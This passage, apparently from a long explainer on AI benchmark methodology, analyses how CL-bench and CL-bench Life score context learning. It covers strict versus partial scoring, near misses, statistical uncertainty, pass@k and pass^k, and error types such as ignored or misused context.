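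Correcting near misses would raise the strict score much more than the requirement average. Fixing the 243 answers that failed only one requirement would raise the strict score from 9.6% to 22.4%, but the average by only 0.8 points, because 243 is a tiny share of the benchmark's 31,607 requirements. Fixing all 810 near misses would raise the strict score to 52.3% and the average by four to six points. These gains are hard to get in practice because a revision that meets one requirement can make the answer fail another.

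Stronger models also produce many near misses. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 failed exactly one requirement on 281 tasks, compared with 243 for Qwen3.5-4B, even though GPT-5.1 solved over twice as many tasks. The number of near misses is a poor measure of quality on its own because, as a model improves, some near misses become passes while some worse answers become near misses.

Counting failed requirements also ignores how many requirements a task has. The drone answer met two of its four requirements, yet it counts as a near miss. An answer that failed four of the flood task's requirements would not count, although it would have met 88% of the task's requirements. Other benchmarks define near misses differently. The *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), for instance, uses "near-miss" for mostly correct work that fails a single check.

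### Lowering the bar

On *CL-bench Life*, GPT-5.4 passes about 77% of tasks when an answer must meet at least 60% of the requirements, and 19% when it must meet all of them. On about 58% of tasks, its answer meets most but not all of the requirements, and on about 23% it meets fewer than 60%.

Even if a user knew that an answer met at least 60% of its requirements, the chance that it met all of them would be only about one in four.

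The ten models rank in broadly the same order at every threshold from 60% to 100%. The threshold therefore has little effect on which model someone would choose, but they would reach very different conclusions about how far to trust it at 60% and at 100%.

The ranking of the models is stable even though a change of scoring rule can easily reverse the order of two answers. This is probably because the models make a similar mix of serious and minor mistakes, so the reversals mostly cancel out over 405 tasks. A model with an unusual habit might be an exception. For example, a model that always left out units could fail many tasks under strict scoring but lose almost nothing at a 60% threshold.

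Newer models still score much lower under strict scoring than under partial-credit scoring. In *Ask Before You Answer*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran CL-bench Life on Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, GLM-5 and GPT-6-Luna. When the models answered directly, they solved an average of 14.6% of tasks but met about 70% of requirements.

In the study, a requirement is explicit if at least 60% of its main words appear in the user's final request. The models met 81% of explicit requirements and 67% of the rest. A user who checks an almost-passing answer only against their last message may therefore overlook many of its failures.

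### One failure can be trivial or dangerous

The requirement average gives a dangerous omission the same weight as a trivial one, so it can rank a wrong answer above a right one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about the capital of France. One says Paris. The other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing, and it scores higher because the minor requirements outnumber the essential one.

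Giving important requirements more weight should help, but experts don't always choose the weights well. For each of 60 expert-written lists, Aich and colleagues calculated the score of an answer that failed only one essential requirement, the one whose failure lowered the score least. These answers kept 95% of the full score on average. Without weighting, an answer that misses one requirement on a CL-bench list of average length keeps about 94%.

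They also found that in 10 of the 48 lists they could assess, the weights tended to favor the less essential requirements. A simulated panel decided which requirements were essential, so human specialists might disagree with some of these results.

Another approach is to penalize false statements more heavily than omissions. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives one point for each requirement an answer meets, half a point for one it partly meets, nothing for an omission and minus half a point for an error. On a list of 20 requirements, an answer whose only fault is one omission scores 95%, while an answer whose only fault is one error scores 92.5%. The penalty barely changes the score, even if the error would lead to the wrong treatment. The study's separate rates for omissions and errors are more useful because they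 aren't combined into a single score.

An omission can also be as harmful as an error, because a reader who knows the subject may notice a false statement but overlook something missing, like the drone's airspace request.

Strict scoring has the opposite problem, because it gives an almost complete answer the same zero as an almost empty one. In another example from *ContextGuard*, a recipe assistant must never use peanuts or dairy. A user's coconut pie has cracked and her guests are waiting, so she asks for a no-bake peanut butter pie that takes less than five minutes to prepare.

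The first draft and one revision both have a strict score of zero. The first draft contained no dessert recipe and met five of the 15 requirements. The revision would have given the guests a dessert, a pie made with sunflower seed butter that needed ten minutes to set. It met 14 requirements (93%), failing only the one that ruled out baking and chilling.

The answer that passed may be worse than the near miss. It is a "3-Minute Strawberry Jam Pie" whose filling is two tablespoons of jam, a quarter of a cup of almond milk, a quarter of a cup of powdered sugar, and a little vanilla and salt. That makes about half a cup of sweet liquid for a pie meant to serve six. Evidently none of the 15 requirements covers whether the filling would set.

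How serious a failure is depends on what would happen to the person using the answer. The table below applies this standard to requirements from several tasks, any one of which could be the only requirement an answer fails.

| Severity | Missed requirement | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or illegal | Leave dairy out of the pie | A guest with an allergy becomes ill |
| Dangerous or illegal | Include the airspace request in the drone's workflow | The flight is illegal |
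| Misleading | Give correct monthly totals for convenience-store spending | The user plans her savings with the wrong figures |
| Inconvenient | Avoid baking or chilling | The guests wait ten minutes |
| Negligible | State the units of the electron's position | The angle is still correct |

The type of requirement an answer misses is a poor guide to how serious the failure is. In one CL-bench Life task that Qi, Hu and colleagues describe, a user pastes in fifty chess games and mentions being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two messages later, the user asks which moves would have been better. All four models answered in chess notation. This is a formatting failure, but it leaves the user with an answer they can't easily read. In the flood task, badly formed JSON could stop an evacuation order from getting through.

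### Reporting near misses

An evaluator can make near misses much easier to interpret by publishing three things alongside the scores.

**A histogram of failures** shows how many answers failed no requirements, one, two, three and so on. Exact numbers are better than groups such as "4–8" because they let readers choose their own definition of a near miss. The evaluator should also publish how many requirements each task has, so readers can distinguish two failures out of four from two out of 33.

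Missing answers need their own column because they can change the results a lot. *IatroBench* (2026) scores medical answers separately on the potential harm from omissions and from false or dangerous statements. Among six models, GPT-5.2 had the lowest average score for harmful statements (0.09) but the second-highest for omissions (1.13). Its 125 outputs included 18 empty ones, each with an omission score of 4. Without those, its average omission score would be about 0.65, the lowest of the six. A hospital would want to know about both empty outputs and omissions in written answers, but the two problems need different fixes.

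**Counting one-failure answers by severity** requires a reviewer who understands how people would use the answers. After ruling out a judging error, the reviewer should rate the failure's severity without knowing which model wrote the answer. A second reviewer should rate some of the same answers to show how much the ratings depend on personal opinion.

Reviewing Qwen3.5-4B's 243 one-failure answers at five minutes each would take about 20 hours, roughly as long as CL-bench's experts spent on a single context. A random sample of 100 would take about eight hours. If the full review found that 60 of the 243 failures were negligible, the evaluator could report the strict score of 9.6% and add that 12.8% of all the answers were fit to use.

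The existing analyses don't show how many of the answers that almost pass would have been safe to use. Zhong and colleagues report that in 75.3% of GPT-5.1's answers that missed only one requirement, the requirement concerned a rule set by the context, not a fact. Such rules might cover anything from a safety check to the tone of a reply.

**The share of answers that fail only on format** measures how much of a low score comes from presentation. To calculate it, the evaluator labels the format requirements and recomputes the strict score without them. The share is the increase in the score.

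*CL-bench Life* doesn't report this share, but its error analysis shows that format explains at most a small part of GPT-5.4's failures. About 13.2% of the model's failed answers contained a format error, and many of those probably had other faults too. Even if none did, ignoring format would raise its strict score only from 19.3% to about 30%.

In *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of structured reasoning about arguments, only 6 of 11,671 failed answers (0.1%) had the right content in the wrong layout. Another 10.4% were cut off, were unreadable or lacked a recognizable answer, and some of those may also have contained correct reasoning. CL-bench's tasks have many more rules about presentation, so layout alone probably accounts for a larger share of its failures.

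*SQBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on production-style work, makes a similar comparison with a wider set of conditions. Of 2,348 results that completed the job, 113 (4.8%) failed the strict test because they triggered a risk condition. The most common problems involved resource limits, the state of the context and delivery format. Exceeding a resource limit could cost a company money, while a delivery in the wrong format might take a minute to fix, so the combined figure needs a breakdown by type of problem.

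The format label needs care for the same reason. A requirement should count as mere format only if the user could still understand an answer that breaks it, and any software that receives the answer could still process it. Avoiding chess notation for a user who finds it hard to read is more than a format requirement, and so is writing valid JSON for a program that has to act on the answer.

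## Comparing models and measuring reliability over repeated runs

Dou and colleagues tested ten models on CL-bench for their February 2026 paper. *CL-bench Life*, published in April, reports results for ten models on the companion benchmark. The table gives each model's strict score, averaged over three runs, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

| Rank | CL-bench, February 2026 | Score | CL-bench Life, April 2026 | Score |
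|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1 | 23.7% ± 0.5 | GPT-5.4 | 19.3% ± 0.5 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% ± 1.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0% ± 1.3 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2 | 18.1% ± 0.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.9% ± 1.2 |
| 4 | o3 | 17.8% ± 0.2 | Hy3 preview | 15.7% ± 0.9 |
| 5 | Kimi K2 | 17.6% ± 0.6 | Seed 2.0 Pro | 15.5% ± 1.7 |
| 6 | HY 2.0 | 17.2% ± 0.6 | Kimi K2.5 | 13.2% ± 0.8 |
| 7 | Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% ± 0.3 | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 12.4% ± 0.1 |
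| 8 | Qwen 3 Max | 14.1% ± 0.1 | Grok 4.20 | 11.9% ± 0.4 |
| 9 | Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% ± 0.1 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.5% ± 0.4 |
| 10 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% ± 0.4 | MiniMax M2.5 | 6.3% ± 1.0 |
| Mean | | 17.2% | | 13.8% |

GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5.1 but scored 5.6 points lower. DeepSeek V3.2 is the only model in both rankings, and it did worse on CL-bench Life. This suggests the everyday tasks are harder, though the two benchmarks also use different judge settings.

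A model's score also depends on its reasoning effort setting. According to Dou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of CL-bench at low effort, which would have put it level with Claude Opus 4.5. On CL-bench Life, GPT-5.4 scored roughly 15% at low effort and about 22% at the highest setting. That difference is larger than the gap between first and fifth place, so a score means little unless the evaluator also reports the effort setting.

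### The newest scores

Qi and colleagues published the most recent results on CL-bench Life in October 2026. They ran each model once, at high reasoning effort.

| Model | Strict score | Requirement average |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 19.0% | 74.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 17.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.1% | 67.1% |
| GLM-5 | 9.9% | 64.0% |

Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 each scored almost six points higher than the Kimi and Grok models in the April ranking. Among models answering directly, Hy4-preview still has the highest scores, 27.6% on CL-bench and 21.5% on CL-bench Life, which the AllSpark Team reported in September. With added methods, Zhong and colleagues reached 28.1% on CL-bench using GPT-5.1, and Qi and colleagues reached 28.4% on CL-bench Life using Grok 4.7.

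LLM Stats' *CL-bench Leaderboard* lists a single model, MiniMax M3, at 20.5%. It describes CL-bench as a test of coding and agentic tasks, which doesn't fit the benchmark from Tencent and Fudan, so the source is worth checking before adding that score to a table. CL-bench is easy to confuse with the similarly named *Continual Learning Bench*.

None of these scores comes from Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or a Gemini 4 model, so they don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 learn from context. Those models could score much higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro came third on CL-bench Life in April, but on the spreadsheet benchmark from Garre and colleagues, which also uses strict scoring, Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3%, 28 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

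New scores reach the public leaderboard only if someone submits them. The README for the benchmarks' code asks developers to run the tests and send in their marked answers, which the makers then verify. A developer whose model did badly has little reason to submit the results. Epoch AI's charts draw on this leaderboard, so they have the same gaps.

### Uncertainty from the choice of tasks

The plus-or-minus figures measure how much a score varies when a model attempts the same tasks again, not how much it would change with different tasks of the same kind. A model that gave identical answers every time would have a spread of zero even on a test with ten tasks, which is too few to rank models reliably.

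The standard error measures this second kind of uncertainty. For a strict score *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is approximately:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For GPT-5.4 on CL-bench Life, the standard error is √(0.193 × 0.807 / 405), or about 2.0 points, four times the published ±0.5. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from about 15.5% to 23.1%.

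The formula applies to a single run and includes some run-to-run variation. Averaging three runs removes part of that variation and probably lowers the standard error to about 1.7 points. More runs would lower it very little further because they would use the same 405 tasks.

The top three models on CL-bench Life are therefore hard to rank. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.3 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of that gap is √(2.0² + 1.9²), or about 2.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 might well have come first on another set of tasks. The 13-point gap between GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.5 is far too large to be due to chance in the selection of tasks.

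By the same calculation, Kimi K3 scores 5.8 ± 5.0 points higher than Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4.7 scores 5.6 ± 4.9 points higher than Grok 4.20. Both gains are just large enough to be convincing if we ignore small differences in how the two teams ran the test.

Results for parts of a benchmark are much less certain. *CL-bench Life* interprets differences in scores across its nine subcategories as distinct strengths of particular models, but each subcategory has only 45 tasks. On game logs, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 30.4%. The gap is less than two tasks, and each score has a standard error of about seven points.

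Repeated attempts can make a test look larger than it is. Garre and colleagues gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, or 350 answers per model. If those were 350 separate tasks, the standard error of Gemini 4 Argon's score would be 2.6 points. They correctly base the standard error on the 70 tasks and report it as at most 5.8 points.

### Tasks that share a context

CL-bench has 1,899 tasks, so the formula gives GPT-5.1 a standard error of 1.0 point. This is too low because the tasks share 500 contexts, and a model that misreads a context may fail several tasks as a result.

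The size of the correction depends on how strongly results within a context are correlated. With *m* tasks per context and a correlation of *r* between their results, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). CL-bench averages 3.8 tasks per context, so a correlation of 0.2 would give GPT-5.1 a standard error of 1.2 points. If all the tasks in a context always passed or failed together, it would be 1.9 points, the same as for a test with 500 independent tasks.

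GPT-5.1's 5.6-point lead over GPT-5.2 exceeds the 95% margin of about ±5.0 even at the highest correlation in this range. The choice of tasks is therefore unlikely to explain this lead, though the judge, also GPT-5.1, may have favored its own answers. GPT-5.1's 2.6-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is less certain, because the margin would be about ±2.7 even if every task were independent.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with company data, has a similar structure because many of its tasks are variants of a shared scenario. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the 146 underlying scenarios instead of the individual tasks. An evaluator could do the same with CL-bench's 500 contexts. CL-bench Life has one task per context, so it doesn't need this correction.

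### Comparing two models task by task

When two models have done the same tasks, a paired comparison uses the difference between their scores on each task. Treating the scores as independent wastes information. Some tasks are hard or easy for every model, and these don't help show which model is better.

Suppose GPT-5.4 solves 78 of the 405 tasks on CL-bench Life and Claude Opus 4.6 solves 69, which is close to their real scores, and that both models solve 45 of the same tasks. GPT-5.4 then solves 33 tasks that Claude misses, and Claude solves 24 that GPT-5.4 misses. Only these 57 tasks affect the gap between the scores. The standard error of the gap is about √57 / 405, or 1.9 points, compared with 2.7 for an unpaired comparison. GPT-5.4's lead of 2.2 points could still be due to chance, because it is within the margin of error of ±3.7 points. If the models disagreed at the same rate on a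 larger test, the test would need about 1,100 tasks to distinguish a lead of that size from chance.

Results from Qi and colleagues show how pairing can narrow the interval around a difference. They compared two methods on the same model, Kimi K3, which solved 24.7% of tasks with one and 21.7% with the other. Their paired 95% interval for the difference is about ±4.2 points, while the unpaired formula gives ±5.8.

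A paired comparison of two models on CL-bench would take four steps:

1. Run both models on every task with the same judge, and record how often each model solves each task.
2. Subtract one model's result from the other's for each task, and average the differences.
3. Draw 500 contexts at random from the 500 in the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average difference using all the tasks in the contexts drawn. Do this several thousand times.
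4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of these differences.

This procedure, called a paired bootstrap, needs the result for each task, not just the overall score. Developers already include these results in the files they submit to the leaderboard.

The same method works for the requirement average, which usually gives a more precise comparison. When Qi and colleagues compared their own method with direct answering on Kimi K3, the strict score rose by 5.7 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 9.9. The requirement average rose by 5.9 points, with an interval less than half as wide, from 4.0 to 7.7. Across 16 comparisons on four models, their method clearly led in 11 by the requirement average but only 6 by the strict score. An evaluator with few tasks may therefore detect an improvement in the average long before they can tell whether more tasks pass.

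Models can rank differently under strict and partial-credit scoring, however precisely each score is measured. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5 (37.8% against 33.7%) but earned less partial credit (51.3% against 59.7%). On CL-bench Life, the ranking changes little at looser thresholds, so such reversals are probably less common there.

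### Passing once and passing every time

A company that uses a model every day may need it to meet every requirement and to succeed every time it does the same job. A model can satisfy one of these demands without the other. For example, a model that always omits the units is consistent but never passes, while another might pass half the time and make a different mistake in each of its other answers.

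Two measures describe success over repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task and the runs are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. Putting the overall score into these formulas is a mistake, because models with the same one can have very different chances of success on individual tasks. The three imaginary models below all score 20% on a single run.

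| Model | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass^4 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always solves the same 20% of tasks | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Erratic: has a 20% chance on every task | 59% | 83% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| Mixed: always solves 10% of tasks, and solves another 20% half the time | 28.8% | 29.9% | 11.3% | 10.1% |

An evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose a model passes a task in four runs out of eight. The eight runs form 28 pairs. Both runs pass in 6 pairs and both fail in another 6, so pass@2 is 22/28, or 79%, and pass^2 is 6/28, or 21%.

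### Repeated runs on CL-bench Life

*CL-bench Life* reports pass@k and pass^k for five models on 50 randomly chosen tasks. Pass@k rose with more runs for every model, but the gains slowed substantially after eight runs. Pass^k fell steeply for every model, and GPT-5.4's score had already dropped a lot by four runs.

The mixed model in the table behaves in much the same way. It solves some tasks only on some runs, and after eight runs it has solved nearly all of these at least once. It fails the rest however often it tries. CL-bench Life concludes that the main problem is the difficulty of the tasks, and that extra attempts help little. The slowing rise in pass@k supports this. The fall in pass^k points to a second problem, which is that the model often fails to repeat its success on tasks it can solve.

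With only 50 tasks, the scores are uncertain. A score near 19% would have a standard error of about 5.6 points. The change in score from one run to eight is more trustworthy because it involves the same tasks.

The plus-or-minus figures for the full benchmark allow a rough check. If a model had the same 13.8% chance on every task, its score would typically vary by about 1.7 points between runs. The real spread was usually closer to one point, so the models must have solved many of the same tasks each time. Multiplying the squared spread by the number of tasks gives the average of *p*(1 − *p*), and subtracting this from the mean score gives pass^2. For the average model, pass^2 is 8–10%, depending on which common standard deviation formula produced the published figures. A model that solves a task in one run therefore has roughly a 60–75% chance of solving it in the next.

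The same calculation for CL-bench gives only about 35–55%. Three runs per model are too few for a firm estimate, but models seem to repeat their successes less often on CL-bench.

Inconsistent judging could explain part of this. Suppose a model gives a perfect answer every time, and the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each requirement. On a list of 13.2 requirements, the average for CL-bench Life, each answer would pass about 77% of the time. Pass^4 would be 34%, while pass@4 would be above 99%. An evaluator who reports pass^k should first have the judge mark the same answers several times, to find out how much of the decline comes from the judge.

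A high pass@k is also useful only if someone can pick out the successful answer. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gave models eight trials per task. Counting only the best trial raised Claude Fable 5.2's average score from 54.6% to 68.3%. But the benchmark identifies the best trial by its score, which a user doesn't have. The drone operator could ask for eight workflows and still not know which included the airspace request.

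More attempts don't always lead to many more completed tasks, even when the best attempt is selected every time. On the hard tasks in *SWE-Nexus*, four attempts raised the average share of completed tasks only from 7.4% to 10.2%. Partial credit rose from 28.1% to 36.3%, because the extra attempts mostly improved solutions that remained incomplete.

### Consistency on easy questions

Models can be unreliable even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

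The failure rate rose from about 3% to 14%. Five independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed about 86% of the time (0.97⁵), which is almost the same result. A company might let a model work unsupervised after seeing a single-try score of 97%, but it would reconsider after seeing the consistency score.

This test is broader than pass^k on CL-bench Life because it includes close variants of a task, while pass^k repeats exactly the same task. A model might solve the drone task every time for drone D-998 and Sector 4 but leave out the airspace request when the operator names another drone. Context-learning benchmarks could test for this by changing a few details in the request and updating the requirements to match.

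### Judging whole projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, scores each project as pass or fail without a list of requirements. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. This comparison provides the human baseline that CL-bench lacks. Unlike under strict scoring, work with a small flaw that a client wouldn't mind can still pass.

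The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The number of projects that a client could accept grew about sixteenfold in 13 months, though partial-credit scores might have shown a steadier rise. The top score in CL-bench's original ranking, 23.7%, is a strict score from February 2026, so it is a poor guide to what the best models can do in December.

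## Finding out why an answer failed and whether the context was learned

Developers need to know why an answer failed, because a model that overlooks rules needs a different fix from one that finds them and applies them badly. They also need to know whether a model that passed learned anything from the context. Scores alone don't show either. CL-bench and CL-bench Life partly address this by sorting failed answers into types of error.

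### Four overlapping labels

Both benchmarks use the same four labels, which *CL-bench Life* defines. The table gives the share of each model's failed answers with each type of error.

| Label | What is wrong with the answer | GPT-5.1, CL-bench | GPT-5.4, CL-bench Life | DeepSeek V3.2, CL-bench | DeepSeek V3.2, CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context ignored | A necessary fact or constraint never appears | 55.3% | 36.0% | 66.1% | 39.1% |
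| Context misused | It misreads part of the context or combines parts wrongly | 61.5% | 79.7% | 60.0% | 83.1% |
| Format error | It breaks a rule about the output's form, whether or not the content is right | 35.3% | 13.2% | 38.4% | 15.3% |
| Refusal | It declines the task or wrongly claims that information is missing | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

One answer can have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

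Misuse is more common on CL-bench Life than on CL-bench, while ignored context and format errors are less common. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model tested on both benchmarks, shows the same pattern as the two GPT models, so the difference probably comes from the benchmarks, not the models. Everyday records have fewer layout rules and more scattered facts to combine, though CL-bench Life may also have applied the labels differently.

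The labels are coarse, since an answer gets "context misused" whether it misreads one figure or ten. Some failures fit more than one label, or none. The drone workflow omits the airspace request, which counts as ignoring the context. But if the error code in its rationale belongs to that request, the answer also misused the context. In the electron task, the missing units don't clearly fit any label, since they weren't in the data and aren't a matter of layout.

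Shares of failures can also mislead when models fail at different rates. Dou and colleagues observe that stronger models ignore the context less, while misuse stays above roughly 60% of failures for every model. GPT-5.1 misused the context in about 47% of all its answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about 52%. The gap is wider for ignoring the context, which GPT-5.1 did in 42% of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in 57%. Dou and colleagues' observation therefore holds, but the stronger model also misuses the context less often.

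*CL-bench Life* uses more specific labels for errors in group chats and meeting transcripts. A label such as "confuses roles" is more useful to a developer than "misuses context". Models attribute statements to the wrong person, fail to notice that two names refer to the same person, rely on information that someone later corrected, or, most often, confuse who has authority. In one case, Alice had created a Slack channel and set its working rules, but Clara made the final decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook Clara for Alice's subordinate, then misread the rest of the reporting structure.

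### How much of the score is about format?

Format errors appear in 35.3% of GPT-5.1's failures on CL-bench, or about 27% of all its answers. Ignoring format would raise its strict score from 23.7% to an upper limit of about 51% if none of those answers had any other fault, but wouldn't change the score if all of them did. The corresponding upper limit for GPT-5.4 on CL-bench Life is about 30%, so format could matter much more on CL-bench.

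The other labels don't narrow this range. The two context labels could together cover all of GPT-5.1's failures, because their shares add up to 116.8%. They could also overlap so much that 38.5% of failures have neither label, in which case every format error could be the answer's only fault. Only the share of answers that fail on format alone would settle the question.

That share could affect the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 made format errors in about 32% of all its CL-bench answers, five points more than GPT-5.1, and its strict score is only 2.6 points lower. It might learn from contexts as well as GPT-5.1 does but follow layout rules less reliably. The published figures are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it.

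### Finding a law and applying a rule

CL-bench's hardest category is empirical discovery and simulation, where the ten models averaged 11.8%, roughly six points below the other categories. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the type of reasoning involved, since a model has to work out laws from data or act within a simulated environment, while in the other categories it applies knowledge that the context states.

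The explanation is plausible, but the category is too mixed to test it. It includes the question about who "the Corporation" is in Ontario's elevator regulations, which has nothing to do with finding laws in data, and the gallium task, where the model mostly takes starting values from an article. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, more than its overall score, and 16.8% of those with observational data. Most models scored below 11% on simulated environments. If these groups are similar in size, each has only about 65 tasks, so the 31.1% has a standard error of nearly six points. The category also has the longest inputs.

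A fairer comparison would give the model the same law in two forms. One version of the electron task could supply the table of positions, and the other could state the electron's speed along the field and around it. The user's question would stay the same, so the difference in scores would measure how hard it is to get the speeds from the data.

When tasks state their rules, scores vary widely with how a model must use those rules. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks about regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 points lower on legal advice than on regulations. Dou and colleagues compare the regulations to reference manuals, in which a model has to find a provision and apply it. Legal advice requires it to identify the parties, evaluate evidence and reach a judgment. Most models solved less than 15% of the tasks about unfamiliar mathematical systems,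 where the rules are also explicit.

### More reasoning and longer contexts

More reasoning helped only modestly on CL-bench, which suggests that too little thinking isn't the main reason models fail. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 21.2% to 23.7%, a gain of about 48 tasks out of 1,899. Its scores on management tasks and experimental data each rose by 5.9 points. GPT-5.2 gained little or did worse on several groups of tasks. Kimi K2 benefited most, with its reasoning version scoring 5.7 points higher than its non-reasoning version.

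The strict score may understate the benefit because it doesn't count partial improvements. Comparing the average share of requirements met at the two settings would show by how much.

Models that reason at greater length don't always do better. On CL-bench Life, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved around 17% of tasks using an average of about 2,700 reasoning tokens, while Seed 2.0 Pro solved around 15% using about 6,700.

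The effect of context length is harder to isolate. As described earlier, every model's score on CL-bench falls steeply as contexts get longer, though GPT-5.1 held up best, scoring 16.2% on contexts above 32,000 tokens. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text describes a group above 120,000 tokens, which can't be right if the longest input is 65,000. Higher reasoning effort often made little difference on the shortest contexts but helped more models on the longest, so too little reasoning may explain some of the decline.

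On CL-bench Life, scores don't consistently decline as contexts get longer when models use reasoning. GPT-5.4 scored 23.1% on contexts above 32,000 tokens, its best result at any length, and Qwen 3.5 Plus also did best there, at 16.3%. *CL-bench Life* concludes that length alone doesn't determine difficulty.

But the long contexts contain different tasks from the short ones. In two of the three categories, contexts average about 13,000 tokens and never exceed 35,000, so nearly all of the longest ones must be behavioral records. These include game logs, on which GPT-5.4 scored 30.4%. Its good result on long contexts may reflect relatively easy tasks. An evaluator could separate the effect of length from that of task difficulty by adding irrelevant material to a short context and running the same task again.

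Results about length also go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained, and 44% had expired. One expired finding was that models miss facts in the middle of long contexts. Models still had trouble with instructions spread over several turns, but less than before. CL-bench's length results come from models available in February 2026, so an evaluator should repeat the comparison before blaming a newer model's failures on length.

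### The same problem in six formats

*StateBench* (2026), a benchmark from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, varies length while keeping the type of problem the same. It tests state tracking, or following facts that change over a long document. In a mystery novel, for example, if John gives Mary the knife shortly before the murder, a reader needs to know that she now has it.

Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal describe the design in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). Each problem has between 2 and 16 variables, which go through anywhere from 11 to 64,000 assignments. There are four levels of difficulty:

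| Level | Type of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, because each variable keeps its first value | x = 4 |
| 2 | A new value replaces the old one | x = 4, then x = 2 |
| 3 | The new value depends on the old one | x = x + 5 |
| 4 | Variables can swap values | x and y trade places |

The four versions of a problem have the same number of variables and put the assignments in the same places, so differences between levels come mainly from the type of change.

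Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on levels 1 and 2. On levels 3 and 4, their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Input length alone didn't cause this drop, because the harder problems also require the models to get many more steps right. In a typical problem at level 3 or 4, about three-quarters of the steps could change the final result if their values were altered, compared with 8% at levels 1 and 2.

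Something similar may happen in context-learning tasks. A model has to include every relevant line of four months of bank statements to total a user's spending at convenience stores, but it can skip most of an equally long manual to find a single rule.

StateBench also presents each problem in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet edits, and people moving between rooms. One format imitates RULER, an older test of long-context ability, by scattering "special magic numbers" through unrelated text. On level 1, small models were almost perfect in the RULER format but close to chance when the same problems appeared as spreadsheet edits. This level involves no changes to track, so the gap must come from the presentation. Models with 7 billion parameters (the weights set during training) also did better on long sequences in the RULER format. The comparison included no models larger than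 this, so frontier models may be less sensitive to format.

For its main results on these smaller models, the paper reports each model's best score across the six formats. This resembles pass@k, where one success in several attempts is enough. The best score is a reasonable test of whether a model has an ability at all, but it doesn't show whether the model can handle the particular format a user needs, such as a spreadsheet. An evaluator could also report the share of problems that a model solves in all six formats, which would resemble pass^k.

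CL-bench presents each context in only one form. If a model fails on the drone manual, the cause might be the rules themselves or the way the manual presents them. Rewriting the manual as a table or as plain prose, while keeping the requirements the same, would help an evaluator find out which.

StateBench tests only part of context learning, because storing and swapping values are familiar operations and only the values are new. The group-chat error closest to what it tests is relying on outdated information, which is one of the less common errors.

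### What it could mean to "internalize" a context

Dou and colleagues write that models must internalize new knowledge and apply it flexibly. A person who has internalized a manual can usually do the job without it, but a model that has learned the manual only from context can't, because its weights haven't changed. Removing the manual from the input removes the knowledge too, which is why no-context tests work.

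The word could instead refer to what happens inside the model as it reads. The model may form a temporary internal representation of the rules, or of the situation they apply to. Researchers look for such representations with probes, small classifiers that predict a piece of information from the model's internal activity.

However, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Baked-in State Probing* (2022) examined earlier evidence from probes that models could track the state of the world in simple procedural texts. A test based on the models' own predictions gave different results, which suggests that the models either hadn't captured the state or weren't using it. The distinction still matters for today's far more capable models, because the drone operator's workflow would be illegal even if a probe found the airspace request in Gemini 3 Pro's internal activity.

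A more practical definition is that a model has internalized a rule if it uses the rule correctly wherever the rule applies, including in cases the context never mentions and in requests that don't point to the rule. An evaluator can test this without access to the model's internals, but one correct answer is weak evidence.

### Three explanations for a pass

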